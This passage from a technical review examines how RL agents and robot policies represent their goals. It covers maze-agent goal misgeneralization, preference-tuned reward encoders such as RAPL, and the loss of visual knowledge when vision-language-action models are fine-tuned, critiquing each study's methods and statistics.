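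Recognition regret also measures more than missing information. In the test mazes, the filters in the last two rows produce identical images, all grey and with the door's position hidden. But the encoder that had trained on colours had a recognition regret of 0.607, while the one that had never seen them had 0.256. More than half of the 0.607 must therefore have a cause other than missing information. Perhaps the encoder handled grey badly after training on colours, or the new head didn't reach the best performance that the encoder allowed.

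Pong gave a clearer result. Hüyük and colleagues made the game deterministic and added a progress bar that counted frames, so an agent could win by memorising when to make each move. When they changed the starting position, an agent that had seen the whole screen had a regret of 0.655, of which 0.652 was decision regret. An agent that had seen only the bar had a recognition regret of 0.737, which confirms that the bar was no longer enough to play well. The whole-screen agent's encoder must therefore have represented the game itself, and a new head could use it to play almost perfectly.

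Shrinking the encoder's output did not reduce total regret in the key-and-door mazes. It lowered the decision regret of the agent with the full image, but raised recognition regret because the encoder kept the colour and lost the information that mattered.

Mini and colleagues did not run this test on the cheese agent. They could freeze the network up to the layer with the cheese channels and retrain the rest on mazes where the cheese can be anywhere. Recognition regret would probably be low, because those channels already locate the cheese in unfamiliar places. Freezing all 15 convolutional layers instead could change the regret.

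### Where the cheese loses to the corner

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a forum post, reports preliminary work on the last convolutional layer of the same agent. Its author compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes. In other mazes too, its total activation tended to be high when the cheese was above the agent.

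The next analysis covered decision squares where this total was above 30. When the cheese was in its training region, the way to the cheese was up in 99.5% of 1,000 mazes, and the agent almost always went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in 95% of mazes, but up was the way to the cheese in only 39%. In the rest, up was the way to the corner. A channel for "right" showed the same pattern.

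The author interprets a high value as a signal that the cheese is up, which later layers rely on even in mazes where it is wrong. It could equally be a signal to go up, whatever the reason. Training can't distinguish these interpretations, because the agent's direction and the direction to the cheese were nearly always the same there. In unfamiliar mazes, the channel matched the agent's move much better than it matched the direction to the cheese, which favours the second interpretation.

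In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting the channel to zero raised the agent's rate of finding the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel pushes the agent up. It is weaker evidence about the agent's pursuit of cheese, because removing any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom.

Together with the cheese channels, these results suggest that the failure arises between the middle of the network and its last convolutional layer. The network still represents the cheese's position halfway through, but by the end of the convolutional layers some channels already favour the way to the corner. Whether the fault lies in the encoder or the head depends on where the tester divides the two, so a report of recognition regret needs to specify the layer where that division was made.

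### Agents with more than one target

The cheese agent has one intended target, and 11 channels track it. In preliminary work on Heist, another Procgen game, researchers studied an agent with several targets. It must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. When the researchers placed each object at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded to all four, but at different levels. Someone looking for a separate "blue key" channel in the same layers could have wrongly concluded that the network didn't represent the blue key.

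In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time, a habit left over from training. Adding 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time. The researchers could not fully explain why a negative shift favoured the last key in the sequence.

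They have a better-supported account of how the agent chooses where to go. Strong negative activations mark the areas it still has to visit, and these fade as it collects each object. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the remaining arm every time, whichever object lay there. Zero is within this layer's normal range, so the usual objection to extreme edits doesn't apply. However, the edit changes the appeal of a place rather than the identity of an object.

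Their linear probe for the current target scored 99.3% in a middle layer but only 20% in the first layer, no better than chance, even though some single channels in the first layer detected particular objects with over 90% accuracy. A linear probe on the whole layer can use those channels, so its low score probably comes from a problem in training. A layer-by-layer chart of such scores could easily mislead a reader about where the network first represents its target.

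In another preliminary study, a researcher found the opposite pattern, good probe scores but little control, in an agent that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that received symbols instead of images. Linear probes on its activations accurately predicted what it would do next, such as which item it would gather or craft, but so did probes on the raw input. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

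The researcher concluded that the agent doesn't represent these goals explicitly. The comparison with raw input supports a narrower claim, that the network doesn't make the goals easier to read than the input does. An agent could still compute its next goal from the input and use it. The failed steering is better evidence against the idea that the agent does this, though the probes may have found directions that the agent doesn't use.

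Changing the weights worked, although changing the activations had not. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, with a penalty on changes to the weights. Copying the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights, at most 1% of the total, into the original agent was enough to make it perform as well on the new task as the fine-tuned copy. When the researcher copied the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

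This controls the agent effectively but reveals little about what the original agent represented. The penalty favours solutions that change the weights as little as possible, so the small number of important weights is partly a product of the method. The fine-tuning may also have created the preference for cows rather than revealed an existing one. Editing an activation in the cheese agent avoids this ambiguity because the trained weights don't change, so any response to the edit must come from what the network had already learned.

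## Robot encoders fine-tuned on human preferences

The maze agent's network represented the cheese, but the corner still influenced its route. Designers could try to prevent such conflicts by tuning the encoder on people's judgements of what matters. Tian and colleagues did this for robots with a method called Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL). They tuned the encoder on a person's rankings of short videos of a robot at work, then trained a robot with a reward computed using that encoder.

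### When two encoders agree

Tian and colleagues state their triplet test of alignment formally. For three videos i, j and k, an encoder φ and a distance d, they define the set

S(φ) = {(i, j, k) : d(φ(i), φ(j)) < d(φ(i), φ(k))},

which lists every case where j is closer to i than k is. They model the person as having an encoder too. The alignment problem is to find a robot encoder whose set differs as little as possible from the person's. Only the order of the distances counts, whereas RSA and CKA also depend on their sizes.

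In the room with the ball, suppose the person represents only which side the ball is on. For each of the four states i, let j be the state with the ball on the same side but the other background, and let k be the state with the same background but the ball on the other side. In the person's representation, j is always closer to i than k is.

| Encoder | Distance from i to j | Distance from i to k | Agreement with the person |
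| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (T, 3Z) | 6 | 2 | 0 of 4 |
| (3T, Z) | 2 | 6 | 4 of 4 |

A linear probe trained on all four states would score 100% on both encoders.

The result depends on which triplets the tester uses. If k differs from i in both ball and background, k is 6.32 from i in both encoders, so both match the person's judgment. (T, 3Z) is wrong on every triplet where ball and background conflict and right on the rest, so pooling the two kinds of triplet gives it a score of 50%, the same as guessing.

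### From ranked videos to a reward

Nobody can observe the person's encoder or collect every triplet, so Tian and colleagues use a sample of triplets. The person ranks three videos from best to worst. The best video becomes i, and the second best is treated as closer to i than the worst is. The rankings show how good each video is, but not whether two bad videos are bad for the same reason.

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, turns distances into probabilities:

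P(j is closer to i than k is) = e^(−d(i, j)) / (e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k))).

Tuning adjusts the encoder to make the observed rankings as probable as possible. On the four conflicting triplets in the room, the encoder (T, 3Z) gives the person's answer a probability of only 0.018, so tuning would change that encoder strongly. The encoder (3T, Z) gives the same answer 0.982.

If all the triplets come from training pictures, tuning has little to correct. When i and j show the same state and k shows the other, the encoder (T, 3Z) already gives the right answer a probability of 0.998. The small remaining correction would also make the encoder rely more on the background. If tuning multiplied each of the encoder's two numbers by an adjustable weight, starting at 1, the background's weight would initially grow nine times as fast as the ball's. Human rankings cannot distinguish a target from a cue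 if the two occur together in every ranked video.

The method also needs a distance between whole videos. The encoder turns each frame into a vector, and optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one video to those of another. Each of a video's n frames carries a weight of 1/n. The distance is

d(i, j) = min Σ c(s, t) μ(s, t),

where c(s, t) is the cost of matching frame s of one video to frame t of the other, such as the cosine distance between their vectors, and μ(s, t) is the weight moved between them. In practice, Tian and colleagues add a smoothing term that makes the problem quick to solve.

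Suppose an encoder outputs one number per frame, and two frames are compared by the absolute difference between their numbers. An expert's video has the values 0 and 1, and a robot's has 0 and 0.4. Matching the frames in order gives an average difference of ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.3, and matching them the other way round gives 0.7. The distance between the videos is the smaller average, 0.3.

After tuning, Tian and colleagues freeze the encoder and use the same calculation as a reward. They compare the robot's video with the closest of ten expert videos, and each frame's reward is minus its share of the distance between the two. In the example, the robot's frames earn 0 and −0.3. The calculation ignores frame order, so a video played backwards is the same distance from the expert video as the original. A robot could therefore earn a high reward for reaching the right situations in the wrong order.

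### Avoiding, grouping and clutter

The first experiments used X-Magical, a simple simulator in which an agent pushes objects to a goal region. In the avoiding task, the agent and the object must stay out of a marked zone. In the grouping task, the agent should push two objects together instead of one at a time. In place of a person, a program ranked 150 triplets of videos by a known reward formula. As in all of these simulations, the encoder was a ResNet-18 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuning changed only its new last layer.

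Tian and colleagues compared this with two other ways to learn a reward. One trained a network to predict the reward directly from images, using the same 150 triplets. The other, temporal cycle consistency (TCC), trained an encoder on 500 demonstrations to recognise matching stages of a task, then rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal image.

The TCC reward tracked progress towards the goal, so it was high even in videos where the agent made progress but entered the forbidden zone or pushed the objects separately. Agents trained with the RAPL reward succeeded about 80% of the time on the avoiding task and 60% on the grouping task, roughly as often as agents trained on the true reward. Direct reward prediction was also competitive on these tasks.

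In a more realistic simulation, a Franka robot arm had to group objects on a table. RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, while no baseline got much above 10%. Several baselines used the same optimal-transport reward with a different encoder, so the reward formula alone cannot explain the difference. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, reports success rates of about 45% with 25 triplets, 58% with 50 and 65% with 100.

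They also measured the rank correlation between the learned and true rewards over the course of a video, averaged over 100 videos.

| Source of the reward | Grouping, Franka arm | Clutter, Franka arm | Grouping, Kuka arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet encoder, no preference tuning | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| MVP encoder, tuned on task images without preferences | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

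(MVP is an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of video frames.)

The ImageNet row is the most informative. Because RAPL tuned only the last layer, its reward must depend on information that the ImageNet features already contained. Yet without preference tuning, the geometry of those features gave a reward almost unrelated to the true one. Tuning probably gave more weight to information the encoder already had, as changing (T, 3Z) to (3T, Z) does in the room.

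The table leaves out the TCC encoder. Progress and the true reward both tend to increase as the objects approach the goal, so progress alone could explain some of RAPL's 0.59. But progress can't explain all of RAPL's success, because the robot trained with the TCC encoder and the same transport reward rarely completed the task.

In the clutter task, the robot had to group the rectangular blocks and leave the cubes alone on a table of red, green and blue objects. It succeeded about 65% of the time. In the example Tian and colleagues show, one rectangular block is green and the other red, so no single colour marks the blocks to move. The task therefore tests whether the encoder can ignore irrelevant variation, which is easier than ignoring a cue that always accompanied the target.

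### Transfer to another body

Tian and colleagues tuned the encoder on preferences over videos of the Franka arm, then used its reward to train a Kuka arm, which looks different. The Kuka succeeded about as often as one trained on the true reward, while the baselines' success rates were rarely above zero.

In X-Magical, the encoder was tuned on an agent shaped like a short stick, and the resulting reward was used to train a longer one on the grouping task. The success rate rose from about 60% to 80%, presumably because a longer stick is better at keeping objects together. The reward therefore didn't limit the longer agent to the shorter one's performance.

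For the reward to work on the Kuka, the encoder must place frames of the Kuka close to the matching frames of the Franka. The successful transfer is therefore good evidence that the arm's appearance does not dominate the geometry of the embedding space. It is not a crossed test, though, because the same arm appeared in good and bad training videos, so the arm could not have served as a cue for the preference.

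*HARP-VLA* trains for a similar transfer directly, by adapting an encoder so that robot videos get features like those of matching human videos. The paper calls the result "human-robot aligned", meaning that the features are similar, not that they reflect anyone's judgement of what is relevant.

### What the attention maps show

Tian and colleagues made heat maps of the image areas that contributed most to the encoder's output. The map highlighted the end of the robot arm before tuning, and the objects, the place where the arm touched them and the goal region afterwards. The map for the network trained to predict reward directly from 150 triplets still highlighted the arm and the background. Doubling the number of triplets shifted the highlighting slightly towards the objects.

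This is a form of attribution. Tian and colleagues describe it as applying a linear probe, but it doesn't predict a labelled feature. The ResNet averages its last grid of features over all positions and passes the average through the tuned layer. Both steps are linear, so the positions' contributions add up to the output, apart from any constant. The map shows each position's contribution averaged over the 32 output numbers.

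That average can be zero even when a block has a large effect on distances, for example if the block raises one output number by 5 and lowers another by 5. The maps also show where the information is in the image, but not what it is. A bright patch on a rectangular block could come from an encoder that uses shape or one that uses colour. An encoder that emphasises the arm isn't necessarily following a cue, because the arm's position matters when the task is to push something.

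### What the robot's success says about the encoder

The simulated robots' policies received the true positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, rather than images. Tian and colleagues chose this so that differences in policy design would not affect the comparison of rewards. The tuned encoder was therefore used only to calculate the reward.

A representation can supply a good reward and still be useless for acting. For example, an encoder that reduced each frame to a single number for how well the task was going could supply a good reward, but a policy that received only this number could not locate the blocks. The experiments support the claim that preference tuning improves a visual reward, but they do not establish whether a policy acting from the tuned representation would follow the target.

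The simulated person also made the problem easier because it applied its formula without mistakes. Tian and colleagues chose the videos so that rewards were spread roughly evenly, so the set probably included videos in which the robot made progress while violating the preference. Those videos separate progress from preference, as crossed pictures separate ball from background. A user who ranks whatever videos a robot happens to produce may never see one.

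A direct test would use held-out videos in which the target and a suspected cue vary independently. If the target is shape and the cue is colour, the first video could show the robot grouping red rectangular blocks, the second green rectangular blocks, and the third red cubes. An encoder aligned with the person would place the first video closer to the second than to the third. The score would be the share of triplets the encoder gets right, with 50% expected from guessing.

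Testers could run the triplet test before and after tuning, together with a probe for the shape of the grouped blocks. If the probe succeeded and the triplets failed, the encoder would represent the target but give the colour more weight. If both succeeded and the robot still failed, the more likely causes would be the transport calculation, the choice of expert videos or the policy training. Neither test requires training a robot, so testers could check many encoders and many cues.

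### A failure with a simpler distance

*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) reports less success with triplet tuning in X-Magical. The agents had to push three blocks into a goal zone. The training videos came from three bodies and ranged from failures to complete successes, and the test used a fourth body. A program ranked the videos, as in the RAPL simulations.

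The reward from the encoder tuned on triplets ordered pairs of test videos correctly 67% of the time. Direct reward prediction was correct 85% of the time and produced much better policies, even though it used less training data. Tian and colleagues found the opposite ranking of the two methods with the robot arm.

Mattson and colleagues suggest two explanations for the failure, the mixed quality of the videos and their use of Euclidean distance instead of optimal transport. Their formula, as printed, also compares the best-to-middle distance with the middle-to-worst distance, whereas Tian and colleagues compare the best-to-middle distance with the best-to-worst distance. If three videos have rewards of 10, 3 and 0, the middle one should be nearer the worst, but training with this formula would move it towards the best. The formula could be a misprint, but if they trained with it, it may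 explain part of the failure.

Their results also show why a reward's accuracy is a poor substitute for testing a policy trained on it. An agent trained on a reward that ordered 75% of the pairs correctly could not get a single block close to the goal zone, while an agent trained on one that ordered only 71% correctly was fairly successful. A reward can be right about most videos but still be wrong in the few situations that determine whether the agent learns the task. The rank correlations for RAPL have the same limitation.

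### Real people and real robots

In the 2024 follow-up, Tian and colleagues replaced the simulated person with a real one and used a policy that acts from camera images. They trained a Franka arm on 100 demonstrations for each of three tasks. The user wanted the arm to pick up a cup by the handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and take a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl.

The user ranked 20 examples per task from videos of the trained robot. The researchers tuned an encoder on these examples, used its reward to generate 200 synthetic rankings, and fine-tuned the policy on the synthetic rankings. They tested each policy in 15 arrangements per task, and the user graded the behaviour as good or bad. The table shows the share graded good.

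| Policy | Cup | Fork | Bag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward prediction, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward prediction, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings, no learned reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Over the three tasks, RAPL raised the average from 0.27 to 0.67, an improvement too large to attribute to chance in 45 trials. Its lead over direct prediction with 60 rankings (0.67 against 0.50) is less certain because it amounts to only a few trials on the cup and fork tasks. RAPL matched the average of the policy trained on 100 human rankings, hence the claim that it needs a fifth of the human data. This saving matters in practice because collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

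The researchers trained the policy's own image encoder together with the rest of the policy. The preference-tuned encoder was a separate network that labelled the policy's training data, so the robot's better behaviour doesn't show what the policy's encoder represents. A robot could learn to aim for the cup's handle or for a position that usually coincides with the handle, and it would take a crossed test to tell which it had learned.

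*FDPP* (2025) also fine-tunes this kind of policy on human preferences, and proposes that a vision-language model could generate the preference labels from a short text description. That would save more human effort, but the labels would reflect what that model treats as relevant.

### Leaving the encoder alone

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses very few rankings, about ten labelled pairs of videos, but keeps its encoder frozen after pretraining on videos of everyday human activities. It uses optimal transport to match unlabelled videos to labelled ones and copies the preferences of the labelled videos to their matches. It then trains a reward model on both the labelled and unlabelled videos.

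With ten labels, robots in four simulated manipulation tasks succeeded 67.6% of the time on average, compared with 31.0% without the inherited labels. On a real arm, the success rate rose from 50% to 80% for lifting a banana and from 50% to 70% for opening a drawer, with ten attempts each.

This method depends entirely on the frozen encoder's geometry. In the room, suppose there is only one labelled pair, in which the ball on the left against blue is preferred to the ball on the right against white. The unlabelled pair consists of the two crossed states. With (T, 3Z), the optimal plan matches each crossed state to the labelled state with the same background, so the ball on the right against blue is wrongly labelled as preferred, with the highest possible confidence score. With (3T, Z), the label is correct. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the encoder can carry over to the reward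 and the policy.

They tested robustness by changing the lighting, textures or background in the unlabelled videos but not the labelled ones. Average success on two tasks was 77.6% without changes and between 73.6% and 81.6% with them. They describe these changes as varying by test condition, not by whether the behaviour was good. A distraction that affects good and bad videos alike may leave the matching intact even if the encoder represents it strongly, so a cue that accompanied the preferred videos would be a harder test.

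### Asking people for reasons

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to a crossed one. Their motivating example is a robot that should pick up a large box. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one blue, so a reward that follows colour fits the preferences perfectly. In simulation, they tied colour to size in this way, then swapped the colours so that a reward based only on colour would always be wrong, and measured how often the learned reward still favoured the preferred video.

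The remedy is to ask people for a reason with each preference, such as "because it picks up the large box". A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector ψ. The method splits a video's representation into a part along ψ and a remainder, using the same projection that removed the buzzsaw direction from the CoinRun agent.

Training makes the part along ψ predict the preference. One version also penalises any difference between the rewards from the two videos' remainders. Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the baselines' reward accuracy under changed conditions, and up to twice their policy performance on new tasks.

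The equations don't fully explain the gain. The language model supplies a direction for "large box", but the video encoder must still learn which visual feature to map to it. If size and colour coincided in every comparison, an encoder that put colour along ψ would fit the training data equally well. Comparisons made for other reasons might help separate the two. Testers could check what the encoder learned by measuring how far a video's embedding moves along ψ when only the size changes and when only the colour changes.

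Human teachers can also mark relevant objects and describe them in words while demonstrating a task, as in *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025). During training, the robot uses the markers and descriptions to learn which features to extract from its camera images. It then works without the markers. Unlike the RAPL encoder, the CIVIL encoder provides input to the policy that chooses the robot's actions.

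In one example, a cup always stands next to a bowl during the demonstrations. Robots trained with other methods could learn to focus on the bowl, and these robots failed to make coffee when it was removed. Robots trained with markers and descriptions did better, especially in situations they had not seen. A robot's failure after the bowl is removed shows that it depended on the bowl, or at least that the bowl's absence was disruptive. Moving the bowl to the other side of the cup would be more informative, because a robot that followed the bowl would then reach to the wrong place.

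*GABRIL* (2025) uses the expert's gaze instead. It adds a penalty during training when the activation map of the encoder's last convolutional layer differs from a map of where the expert looked. Agreement with gaze is easy to measure, but the paper acknowledges that experts sometimes look at distractions, and that an encoder could capture everything related to gaze and still discard information needed to choose an action. Even perfect agreement would only show that the encoder responds to the right part of the image. An expert who looks at a red cup could be attending to its colour, its shape or the position of its handle.

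## What fine-tuning for action does to inherited visual features

In the RAPL simulations, fine-tuning changed only the last layer of an image classifier, so the features in the lower layers did not change. Most current robot policies start from a much larger pretrained network and retrain far more of it. One such policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs actions. Its designers hope it will keep the visual knowledge of the vision-language model they built it from.

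### How a model that answers questions becomes a robot policy

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder divides a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. The words of the question become tokens of the same length. A stack of layers called the backbone then combines information from different tokens at each layer, and the model predicts the answer one word at a time.

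To make a VLA, engineers keep this network and train it to output movements. OpenVLA, which grew out of a vision-language model called Prismatic, still predicts one token at a time, but its output tokens stand for small movements. Other VLAs add a separate action head that outputs continuous numbers. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) describes a common design in which the head uses diffusion or flow matching, two methods that turn random numbers into an action over several steps. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained policies whose head predicts several time steps at once. Each time step has seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it.

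Training usually means imitating demonstrations. The loss measures the gap between predicted and demonstrated movements, so it doesn't reward the network for keeping knowledge that the demonstrations don't require.

One policy that Dalal and colleagues trained to pick up a green mug still reached for the green mug 90% of the time when told to pick up a pink one. They conclude that fine-tuning had erased the backbone's representation of colour. But the policy would behave the same way if the backbone still represented both colours and the head did not use the instruction, so testing the conclusion requires measurements inside the network.

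### Measuring the damage

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) made several such measurements on OpenVLA in *Don't Blind Your VLA*. In one, they showed photographs of cups, bottles and knives to OpenVLA and two vision-language models, Prismatic and Qwen2.5-VL, and asked each model "Do you see" followed by an object's name. They recorded the name's representation in the middle layers and plotted the results with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane, keeping close neighbours together where possible. The three objects formed separate clusters in Prismatic and Qwen2.5-VL but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA.

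The t-SNE plots do not clearly measure vision. If each question named the object in the photograph, as the description suggests, a model could form three clusters from the words alone. Asking about a cup while showing a knife would separate the effects of the word and the picture. Kachaev and colleagues call the plots illustrative because t-SNE distorts large-scale distances, and they base their quantitative conclusions on a linear probe.

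They also compared attention maps, which show how much weight a layer gives to each part of the picture. Qwen2.5-VL's attention concentrated on the object named in the question, while OpenVLA's spread into the background or onto other objects. But OpenVLA was not built from Qwen2.5-VL, so some of the difference may have existed before any robot training. Comparing OpenVLA with Prismatic, the model it was built from, would be more informative.

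The linear probe, which sorted photographs into 100 categories, scored 79.88% on the pretrained OpenVLA and 77.48% after fine-tuning on 1,400 simulated demonstrations, a loss of only 2.4 points. The pretrained OpenVLA had already learned to control robots, so this comparison doesn't measure any damage from the original conversion of Prismatic into OpenVLA.

### Testing retained knowledge with a carrot

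Kachaev and colleagues designed the VL-Think tasks to measure that earlier loss. A simulated robot has to put a carrot on the board that matches the instruction, such as the board with a star or the one with a yield sign. The carrot is always easy to grasp, so most failures should come from choosing the wrong board. A vision-language model can't move the carrot, so it gets the opening picture and has to say whether it sees the matching board and whether that board is on the left, in the centre or on the right.

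| What distinguishes the boards | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with a frozen teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Direction of an arrow | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% | 29% |
| Public information sign | 62% | 24% | 30% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Weather icon | 62% | 32% | 27% |

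OpenVLA matched Prismatic on colour and did much worse on most signs and symbols. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that knowledge of colour survived because it is useful for control and appears in robot data, while knowledge of those signs and symbols faded because robot data rarely require it.

With three boards, a robot that chose at random would succeed about 33% of the time. OpenVLA scored below that in five of the eight tasks, so it shows no sign of using those symbols to choose a board. Its visual representation may still encode them, though. Prismatic only had to name a position, while OpenVLA had to act on one, and its training may never have connected words such as "yield" to a movement. Training a probe on each model's backbone to identify the type of sign could show whether OpenVLA lost this information or kept it without using it.

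### Matching a frozen teacher

Kachaev and colleagues' remedy is to match a frozen vision network, the teacher. A second term in the training loss rewards the VLA for representing each patch of an image as the teacher does:

loss = action loss − λ × average of cos(uⱼ, zⱼ) over all patches j.

Here zⱼ is the teacher's vector for patch j, and uⱼ is the vector from a middle layer of the VLA, converted to the teacher's format by a small network called the projector. The weight λ was 0.2.

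They froze the projector at its random starting weights because a trainable projector could learn to imitate the teacher while the VLA itself barely changed. Freezing it raised average success from 54% to 61% on tests with new objects and instructions.

The effect of the added term depends on which features dominate the teacher's representation. In the room with the ball, suppose the VLA's representation is (3T, Z), the teacher's is (T, 3Z), and there is no projector. The cosine between them is (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6 in all four states. Training can raise it to 1 by making the background dominate the VLA's representation too. If the two representations were swapped, the same loss would make the ball more prominent.

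With a teacher called C-RADIOv3, OpenVLA improved in 12 of 13 unfamiliar test conditions. Average success across all 13 rose from about 54% to 60%. The largest gain, from 43% to 58%, came when objects started in new positions. When the target position changed during an episode, success fell from 23% to 20%, which is within the reported variation.

These gains don't show that the teacher restored lost knowledge. In the VL-Think tasks, it helped with colour and shape but made little difference to most of the signs. On the 100-category probe, the aligned network scored 82.13%, above the pretrained OpenVLA, so the teacher had added information or made it easier to read. That is unsurprising, because the teacher scored 87.31%. The choice of teacher also mattered, since average success with SigLIP, another common vision encoder, was about the same as without a teacher.

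Freezing OpenVLA's image encoder kept its inherited features unchanged, but the resulting policy succeeded in only 1% to 5% of trials in every condition. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the fixed features no longer fitted the changing action components. Other VLAs work with frozen parts, so the near-total failure may be specific to this training setup.

Kachaev and colleagues also found that matching the teacher worked better in the middle layers than in early or late ones, and concluded that the main damage occurs in the middle-to-late layers. But a remedy may not work best in the layers where the damage occurred. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT, a version fine-tuned to output continuous actions, and found that the changes were concentrated in the last third of the backbone.

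The same paper compared four OpenVLA-OFT models, each fine-tuned on a different set of tasks. Their middle layers had CKA scores of 0.998 to 0.999 on 30 images. With so few images, these scores are weak evidence that the layers are similar. If each image supplied one vector of 4,096 numbers, two unrelated sets of random vectors would score about 0.99 with the uncorrected formula.

### Following one policy through training

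Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, measured the change during training instead of only before and after. They fine-tuned π0, which combines a backbone of about 2 billion parameters with an action network of about 300 million, on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They saved the policy every 5,000 steps up to step 30,000, giving seven checkpoints including the starting point.

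At each checkpoint, they measured how well the policy's internal activity matched the meaning of its instruction. They averaged the representations at the action-token positions in layer 10 of 18, and used a separate pretrained text encoder to turn the instruction into a vector. They then trained two small neural networks to map both into a shared space where matching pairs lay close together. They trained these networks on eight tasks from each of four groups and tested them on the other two tasks in each group.

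The alignment score combines how often the instruction nearest to an action representation is the correct one with how often the action representation nearest to an instruction is the correct one. It began at 62.74%, fell sharply early in training, partly recovered and then fell again. Success on familiar tasks rose through almost all of training. Success on LIBERO-Pro, which alters the tasks, rose and then fell, much as alignment did after its initial drop.

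The 62.74% score is hard to judge because Xu and colleagues do not state the chance level. Guessing would score 50% if the candidates were only the two held-out tasks from one group, and 12.5% if they were all eight held-out tasks. The score also doesn't measure vision alone, because the policy receives the instruction as input. Where a task has its own recognisable scene, the networks could match the scene to the instruction without using the target object.

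The correlation between alignment and success on the altered tasks was 0.943 across the six checkpoints after the start. This is a rank correlation, which for six checkpoints equals

1 − (sum of squared rank differences) / 35.

A value of 0.943 means that the squared rank differences add up to 2, so the two rankings were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbouring ranks. If all 720 possible orders were equally likely, a match at least this close would occur once in 120 times.

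But the checkpoints came from a single training run, and both measures rose and then fell. Six values that rise and then fall can be ordered in only 32 ways, counting those with the peak at either end. If each measure's order were picked at random from these 32, the two would match this closely about one time in eight. The correlation also leaves out the starting point, where alignment was highest, because there was no trained policy to test yet, so the large early loss of alignment adds no evidence that alignment predicts success.

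At the last checkpoint, alignment was higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. Poor alignment could cause failure, or failed attempts could lower alignment by producing unusual images, such as ones where an object is lying where it shouldn't be. Measuring alignment only on the opening image would help distinguish these explanations.

### Does the remedy work by preserving knowledge?

Xu and colleagues also trained policies to keep their action representations close to the meaning of the instruction, using a different text encoder as the teacher. They divided each representation into a part that had to match the instruction and a part free to hold details of the movement. In a related design for visual features, *FiberTune* (2026) filters out the directions that predict actions and matches only the remainder to a frozen vision network.

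Averaged over three training runs, the method raised π0's success from 88.5% to 90.8% on LIBERO and from 36.1% to 43.8% on another simulated benchmark, SimplerEnv. On a real two-armed robot, success rose from 51.3% to 70.0% on familiar tasks and from 49.5% to 71.0% under altered conditions. These results are stronger evidence for the method than the six checkpoints are, because they come from changing the training and measuring the effect.

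But preserving inherited features cannot explain all of the gains. For a third policy, GR00T N1.6, Xu and colleagues kept the vision-language backbone frozen and trained only the parts that connect it to actions. The backbone's features could not deteriorate, yet the method raised the policy's average success on SimplerEnv from 59.7% to 65.3%. The added loss must have helped the action network use the backbone's features or learn better ones of its own.

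Dalal and colleagues tested preservation more directly by using a frozen copy of the original vision-language model as the teacher. At every layer of the backbone, they penalised the squared difference between the teacher's and the fine-tuned model's representations of the image and instruction. They also trained the fine-tuned model to name the direction of each movement, such as "left" or "up".

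With both additions, average success on LIBERO-Pro rose from 61.0% to 71.9%. Success with the objects' positions swapped rose from 2.3% to 22.6%, a large improvement but still a poor result. The totals don't show how much of the gain came from preserving the representations and how much from naming directions. MAPS, which only limits how far the weights drift, reached 64.9% on the same benchmark. Freezing the whole backbone lowered the average to 43.1%.

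### Fourteen teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested teacher-matching on π0.5, a stronger policy than OpenVLA. They fine-tuned it on 16 simulated two-armed tasks, with 50 demonstrations each, and tested every version in 800 ordinary and 800 altered scenes. Without a teacher, the policy succeeded in 84.00% of the ordinary scenes and 58.13% of the altered ones. None of the eleven off-the-shelf teachers raised the success rate in ordinary scenes by more than 1 percentage point, and all of them lowered it in altered scenes.

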